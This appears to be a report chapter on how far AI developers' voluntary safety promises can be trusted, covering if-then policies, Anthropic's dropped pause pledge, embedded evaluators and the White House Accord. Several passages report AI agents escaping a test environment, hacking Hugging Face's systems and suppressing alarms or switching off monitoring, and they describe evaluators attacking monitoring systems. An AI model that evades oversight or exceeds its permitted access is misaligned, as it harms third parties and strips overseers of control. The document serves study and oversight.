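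The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The White House obtained the signatures in rounds, so the date probably depended more on when it approached a company than on how eager the company was. The gap is therefore weak evidence of advantageous selection, in which the most reliable companies hurry to sign.

Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They were the six highest-scoring companies, with an average of 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that being a leading developer mattered more than signing early.

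Leading developers had more models to test and more reason to publish reports about them. Some of the later signatories hardly developed models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' ordinary business better. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the early signatories' few extra weeks are unlikely to explain the gap.

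Wang and colleagues also scored only companies that signed, so even if every score is right, their study cannot show whether signatories were more reliable than companies that did not sign.

### Seoul and the European code

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.

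The companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. This was easier to check than a promise to protect children, because it had a deadline and outsiders could see whether the document existed. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such a framework in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Even if all 12 were among the 16 original signatories in Seoul, four signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline. A company could also meet the deadline with a weak framework.

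The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but describes ways to comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law and show its compliance in some other way. By August 2025 the European Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the law required.

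xAI's partial signature reveals more than a simple yes or no would have, much as a state's choice among several nuclear agreements reveals how far it will go. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. A company that takes its promises seriously might refuse a code it thinks too broad, and so might one that dislikes the safety rules.

### Promises that start when a model becomes dangerous

The best-known safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will put certain safeguards in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

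The capability in Karnofsky's main example is guiding a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model had this capability could release it only if even a determined user could not get this advice from it, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it could not do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

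People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on this promise, because it requires little more than testing until the capability appears. For the same reason, a company can easily sign it if it expects never to reach that capability, or to change the promise before it does.

The developer also has to find out whether its model has reached the threshold. Developers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and see whether these novices could make the weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as written questions about biology or laboratory work with harmless organisms. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous yet, but one that passes may still be unable to help with the real task.

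This leaves many doubtful cases in which the developer decides whether its own promise applies. Suppose a developer that denies having the capability faces a 20 percent chance that outsiders later prove it wrong, and would then suffer a loss of trust and business worth 30. Its expected loss from denial is 6, so it does better to admit the capability if the promise then requires safeguards that cost 3, but to deny it if the promise requires a pause that costs 20. A stricter promise can therefore make a developer less willing to admit that the promise applies. Ambiguous tests add to this reluctance because they make it harder for outsiders to prove the developer wrong.

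Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and saw this pressure firsthand. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but as an employee he is not a neutral judge.

Anthropic's record is consistent with both following the incentive and judging honestly. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although it was not sure that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. Those safeguards turned out to be affordable. In February 2026 it decided that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a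 model pursuing goals of its own. On its web page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it removed the threshold from its policy.

Other developers kept different amounts of discretion. OpenAI's 2024 framework barred the company from releasing a model whose risk it still rated "high" after safeguards, and required it to stop developing one still rated "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but let the company decide case by case which to apply to each capability.

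### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

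Anthropic's promise always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version allowed this if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Rivals might well do that, so the promise had become much weaker.

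Anthropic also adjusted the policy over time. In 2024 it reported that it had broken its own rules in several small ways. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the stronger safeguards, it announced that their security standard did not cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks protecting against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

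On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement:

- Tests had not produced clear enough evidence of danger to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

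In the policy, the company also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was one reason for the change, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the next safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose. It now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

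Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause under the old policy would have given others good reason to believe that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, whereas a report admitting high risk would attract less attention. They also fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had already thought a real pause unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

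Karnofsky doesn't believe that a policy of this kind would make any leading developer pause for long while others continued. If he is right, any company's promise to pause had very little credibility, and Anthropic gave up a promise that well-informed listeners would already have discounted, though many listeners had not. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

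### Was the promise broken or revised?

A party breaks a promise if it does something the promise forbids while the promise is still in force. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 were a breach, though a trivial one. Version 3.0 of its policy was a revision rather than a breach. The company announced and explained the change, and made it before reaching a point where it accepted that the old policy required a pause. It had always reserved the right to change the policy.

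The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely nevertheless think it broke its commitments. One LessWrong commenter argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure, and that some had chosen their careers on that basis. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, although he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. Another critic wrote that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

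Whether a company will pause as it promised depends on whether it revises the promise before it applies and whether it keeps the promise that remains. If there is a 60 percent chance that it will revise the promise and a 95 percent chance that it will keep whatever promise remains, the chance that it will pause as originally promised is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38 percent. A company can therefore have an excellent record of obeying its current policy even though its original promise was a poor guide to its behavior.

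Openly revising a promise is still better for others than secretly breaking it, because they learn that they should stop relying on it. A regulator that had left the company alone because of the promise can reconsider. An engineer who joined because of it can resign, though she can't take back the work she has done.

How much this helps depends on how early the warning comes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the board to approve changes, but lets a new version take effect on the day the company publishes it. A company facing an expensive pause could therefore remove the obligation without advance notice. If changes took effect only after six months, others would have time to respond, and the company could not escape a pause that was already due. The delay would also bind the company to any mistakes in the policy for longer, which is Karnofsky's main objection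 to rigid promises. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

### What Anthropic promised and did afterwards

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on the models and safeguards that Anthropic's rivals have. They apply only to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The policy contains no promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

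Anthropic still judges whether these conditions apply. In July 2026 it also clarified that the threshold for dramatic acceleration is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

At least one of the goals that were not hard commitments has produced a result that outsiders can partly assess. Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 2027 to become at least as good as all the outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it achieved this in October 2026 with an automated system. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been visible, but Anthropic set the goal, made the comparison and graded the result itself.

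Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models, postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to do research on their successors. No published promise obviously required the company to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted the postponement of training.

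A company that cares about safety would accept such a delay more readily than one that doesn't, so the pause is some evidence that Anthropic cares. But it came after AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, when looking cautious in public was also more useful to a company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing against its own interests, but warns that in other cases circumstances forced it to act.

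The pause also does not restore the old promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants legislation to slow the whole industry, which would make one company's promise less important.

### Did the more reliable developers promise?

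The nine companies that later signed in Seoul had an average White House score of 64 percent, compared with 39 percent for the seven that were not among the original Seoul signatories. This is only rough evidence of advantageous selection, because the seven include Adobe, Apple and Salesforce, which were not among the leading developers of advanced models and may have had little reason to take part. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are the companies most similar to one another, all signed both sets of commitments, so that group has no refuser to compare with the signatories.

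Meta, a leading developer, refused to sign the European code. It had scored 67 percent on the White House commitments, close to the 68 percent average of the seven White House signatories that had signed the whole code by August 2025. The comparison gives no sign that more reliable developers were either more or less likely to sign. But one refusal could not establish a pattern even if the difference were large, and a score based on public documents measures reliability only roughly.

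Anthropic's withdrawal from its promise to pause could be the act of a reliable company or an insincere one. In the earlier model of who promises, reliable parties are the first to leave when a promise becomes too burdensome. Anthropic had one of the highest White House scores and left when the next safeguards looked impossibly expensive. If the model applies here, the developers that still promise to pause may be less reliable on average than Anthropic. But Karnofsky expects that a company that made the same promise only to look good would also abandon it once it became inconvenient.

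But an insincere company would also have a reason to drop the promise just before it applied, to avoid an obvious breach. Anthropic could equally be one of the sincere promisers who misjudge what keeping a promise will require. Karnofsky's account supports this, because he says he and others based the strictest safeguards on what would make the risk low, without first establishing what a company could achieve.

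There is somewhat better evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic while it lasted. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without this policy or one very like it. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He is less sure that it was worth the effort, and he thinks the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security. This is one insider's judgement about one company, and there is no similar company without a policy to compare it with.

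## Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators: checking AI developers' promises

Karnofsky watched Anthropic's safety policy at work from inside the company, and outsiders can only take his word for what he saw. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release, through the kind of API that customers use. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) presented such tests as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims and guard against blind spots. Evaluators could find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but not whether the developer followed its published policy or monitored its own AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks for its staff.

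In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access to its internal systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

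The second followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often got it wrong.

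### Two pledges of access

In September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered essential for checking that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Employee-level access for evaluators could mean many things, since an intern and a head of research are both employees. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean the access given to staff who assess the same risks, or to senior alignment researchers, who work on making models do what their developers intend. They add that a developer should refuse a request for more information only for a specific reason, and should tell the evaluator what it is.

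Both companies then sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, Reuters reported in mid-October. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

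Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. The third has similar publication rights and adds access like an employee's. METR was the only evaluator that Anthropic named at this level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at the first level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also announced work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

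OpenAI published its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, whether training encourages this and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
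- Transluce will assess the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

The table compares the three agreements whose terms are best known.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six evaluators | Six evaluators for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to | A handful of models and selected tests |
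| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | Apollo's own conclusions, with redactions that can cover the supporting evidence | Transluce's own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
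| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Its objections to redactions | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer with a complaint about her managers might well keep quiet under these terms. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

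Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI against gossip but also gives it a say over the evidence that would embarrass it most. Apollo may at least tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that the terms of OpenAI's programme fall clearly short of what Altman promised in September. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies had signed in late September, and Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

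Some of the best evidence comes from an evaluator that accepted the terms. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. It had no obvious reason to belittle its own agreement. METR has more freedom, because it can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

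In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to the NPR report that WXPR carried, the company also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI manager, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The November terms did not meet the pledge, but OpenAI could still meet it.

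Anthropic came closer, at least with METR. But Anthropic itself described those terms, and METR did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about them. A developer that keeps model architecture off limits also gives evaluators less access than many of its own researchers have. Anthropic's other evaluators had narrower rights in October than OpenAI gave Transluce in November, since SecureBio needs approval to publish anything.

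Anthropic pledged first, but it may not have been the more reliable company. Both companies began by seeking control over publication, and Anthropic's position changed during the talks. Pressure from METR and the press may explain its better terms just as well as its character does. The order of events does fit the view that Anthropic was more reliable, since Altman made his promise after Anthropic had made one and while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news, when silence would have been awkward. That view also fits the experiment in which people believed requested promises more than voluntary ones, although promisers kept them no more often.

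### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a developer's safeguards work. If the safeguards have a serious fault, an evaluator with full access will find it 80 percent of the time, and the evaluator never reports a fault that isn't there. If the evaluator reports finding nothing wrong, then by Bayes' rule the listener's estimate rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88 percent.

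Limits on access and publication reduce the value of the same clean report:

| What the evaluator can do | Chance that a serious fault becomes public | Listener's estimate after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Examine everything and publish freely | 80% | 88% |
| Examine half of the systems, chosen at random | 40% | 71% |
| Examine half at random, while the developer suppresses half of the bad findings | 20% | 65% |
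| Examine half, chosen by a developer that knows where its faults are | 0% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the developer shows only systems it knows are sound, so every report is clean and the listener learns nothing. Who picks the systems matters more here than how many the evaluator sees. METR's freedom to set priorities within OpenAI's training run is useful for this reason, although the two first had to agree on the run.

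The right to complain can offset much of the damage from suppressed findings. If the evaluator in the third row can say publicly that the developer removed a finding, a report with neither a fault nor a complaint is worth 71 percent again. METR, Apollo and Transluce all negotiated some form of this right. It works less well when developers with no faults to hide also redact a lot, because readers then can't tell whether a redaction hides a fault or a trade secret. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. The right also doesn't help when the evaluator doesn't know that a system exists.

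As another safeguard, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then act on faults the public never hears about, including those in models OpenAI uses only internally, though outsiders would still have to trust the committee.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI published in September, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Software companies commonly ask for the same delay, because publicizing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. A report published after the repair can still be informative if it describes the original fault, but if it describes only the repaired system, readers may be unable to tell a careless developer from a careful one.

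A six-week visit has a different weakness. The developer knows when it will end, so it could run its safeguards carefully until then and relax afterwards. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, and list unannounced visits as one option. They also want developers to publish a plan for dealing with each report's recommendations. Without a plan, an evaluator may keep finding the same fault.

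Even a thorough evaluator may check the wrong thing. Responsible Care's auditors certified that chemical companies had procedures for reducing waste, but studies found no clear effect on pollution. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a developer reviews every alarm from its monitoring system without checking how often the system fails to raise one. METR's staff tested for such failures more directly by attacking the monitors. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitors and had found a number of new weaknesses there too.

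### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that selects its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose strict evaluators find and publish 80 percent of serious faults and lenient ones only 20 percent. A developer with sound safeguards will get a clean report from either, but one with a serious fault is four times as likely to be exposed if it hires a strict evaluator.

If listeners know which evaluators are strict, the sound developer has good reason to hire one, because people will trust its report more. Hiring a strict evaluator then meets Spence's condition, since it is far riskier for the faulty developer than for the sound one. But if listeners cannot tell evaluators apart, they trust all clean reports equally. The faulty developer hires a lenient evaluator, and the sound one has no reason to accept the trouble of a strict one. Strict evaluators lose work, much as the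 owners of good cars leave the market in Akerlof's model.

An evaluator's published criticism is useful beyond the case it concerns. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, reviewed the argument in May. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR could say this without believing that the risk was high. Five months later Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. A company looking for a lenient evaluator would probably not have done this, although dropping METR after such a review would also have looked bad.

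Payment from a developer gives even a strict evaluator a reason to be lenient. A harsh report may end a contract worth millions, while a lenient one hurts the evaluator only if someone later discovers what it missed. METR says it does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small consultancy. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI will cover the computing bill and provide equipment and desks.

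An unpaid evaluator may still depend on the developer, because it needs access to do this work. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. OpenAI also reviews each staff member Transluce sends. It has legitimate reasons to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a company could use the same power to keep out someone it found too persistent.

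Other business ties can matter as much as fees. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may hope for another offer, and a damaging report would make one less likely. Faculty raises a similar question, because any other business Accenture did with Anthropic would be a reason to stay on good terms.

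The most direct remedy is to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A regulator could assign evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on the whole industry, and rotate them so that none came to depend on one company. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessments to on-site checks in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In the United States, the law gives government inspectors the right to enter sites in those industries, so a bank can't respond to a bad report by inviting a more lenient examiner. Government inspectors may still have too little expertise or hope for a job in the industry. Lack of expertise is a more serious problem in AI, because few people outside the developers have worked with their largest models.

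### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

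1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
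4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other layers and oversees repairs.

The design makes some sense because each layer can catch mistakes in the one before. The internal team might catch a fault in the monitoring software that its engineers missed, and the board committee can overrule a manager who ignores the auditor. But the layers are not fully independent, because the company appoints the internal team, hires the auditor and writes the controls that both of them check. An auditor could find that the controls work as designed even if the design is weak. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the agreement provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards.

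In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the Accord's approach as corporate self-policing. The Accord created no new legal duties, but Trump told reporters it was morally binding. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord became easier to check on 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House announced dates for the commitments. CNA reported that by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

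Outsiders can easily see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of December, but they will learn much less about what the auditor may examine, because the announced dates concern its appointment and not its access or its right to publish. The dates would also let a company hire its auditor a month before settling the minimum standards that the auditor should check. The board's review has the weakest wording, though it is the only step at which somebody has to judge whether the company kept its promises.

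The Accord could also weaken the September pledge. A company can satisfy the third layer with an evaluator that has far less access than an employee. If people come to judge OpenAI by the Accord alone, it can keep that easier promise and gradually abandon the harder one without announcing it. Anthropic at least announced that it was ending its promise to pause, so people who had relied on that promise knew.

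### When a broken pledge breaks the law

Most public pledges create no legal duty, but American law forbids businesses to deceive the public. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and many states have similar laws. Courts can examine a safety pledge under these laws.

Deception law fits claims about current practice better than promises about the future. If a developer says that it tests its models under constant supervision, a court can ask whether that was true when the developer said it. If the developer says that it will hire outside evaluators next year and later changes its mind, the original statement may have been honest. A court would need evidence that the developer never meant to hire them, or that it kept claiming to have the plan after dropping it. The law is therefore better at catching developers who make insincere promises than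 those who give in to temptation later.

California is now testing what such a law covers. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls its promises about safety and security deceptive and alleges that it knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He also claims, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. That assurance was a statement about existing practice, the kind that deception law handles best.

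Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The nuisance claim might not depend on any promise, so he could fail to prove deception and still win a court order. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it has worked extensively and openly to understand and correct the problem. No court has yet decided who is right.

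The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, and at one violation each the penalty would be $200,000, which is very small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court instead counted each person the company had misled as a violation, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

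The case also shows why developers may hesitate to let evaluators in. Part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alarms and switch off monitoring. Charnock and colleagues list legal exposure among developers' reasons for avoiding embedded assessments, and suggest agreeing in advance how to handle findings that a court may demand. If each honest disclosure is used as evidence in a lawsuit, companies will learn to look for problems less closely and disclose less. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by treating a company that reports its own failures more leniently than one that hides them. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so he would presumably argue that it disclosed too little.

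Legal risk can also change what companies promise. A developer that might have to defend each sentence in court has a reason to describe its plans as goals, as Anthropic now does with many of its own. Some of the promises this removes will be empty, but a careful developer may also withdraw a specific promise it would probably have kept, because it cannot rule out an expensive mistake.

### Laws that require an audit

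Legislators don't have to judge whether a developer's promise is sincere if they make the promised action a legal duty. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing its risks, including how they use third parties to assess the danger of a catastrophe and whether their safeguards work. Each year, developers must also "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with that part of the law.

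The law requires every large developer it covers to accept an audit, so agreeing to one is no longer evidence of good character. Commitments that go beyond the minimum, such as granting access to a training run or the right to publish without approval, are still informative. But developers hire their own auditors, so they can look for lenient ones unless regulators set and enforce strict standards for independence. The European code of practice similarly requires signatories to have their models evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders, but the signatories make the arrangements themselves.

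An audit's scope matters as much as who carries it out. An auditor may confirm that a company published a framework and followed it, even if the framework requires very little. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so a law that punishes them only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. The legislature could avoid this by setting minimum safeguards, but it would then have to decide what counts as safe for a technology that changes faster than most statutes.

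State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump signed an order favouring a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*, the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones, including those that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the duty in Illinois stands unless a court or Congress overrides it.

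## Verifying an international agreement on AI

American and Chinese courts cannot order audits of AI developers in each other's countries. If the two governments promise each other to restrain AI, each has to check the other's compliance itself. To verify a limit on advanced models, for example, each would need to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are used for, and whether the resulting models pass the agreed tests. The promises the two governments have made so far are much vaguer than such a limit.

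### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. China announced in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and the White House described the same two steps.

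Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel was still not working a few days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American state broadcaster. Officials were mostly contacting one another directly. NDTV reports in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but that is another promise, not evidence that the channel works.

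A promise to use this channel honestly needs less checking than most promises, because neither government wants to start a war by mistake and both gain from honest use. Either government can also test the line by calling it.

A government that calls the other about a real incident would have difficulty proving it was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how, if one country's AI agents were found inside the other's sensitive infrastructure, the first would convince the second that this was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The caller could offer the agents' records as proof, but those might reveal how its models work and what they can do.

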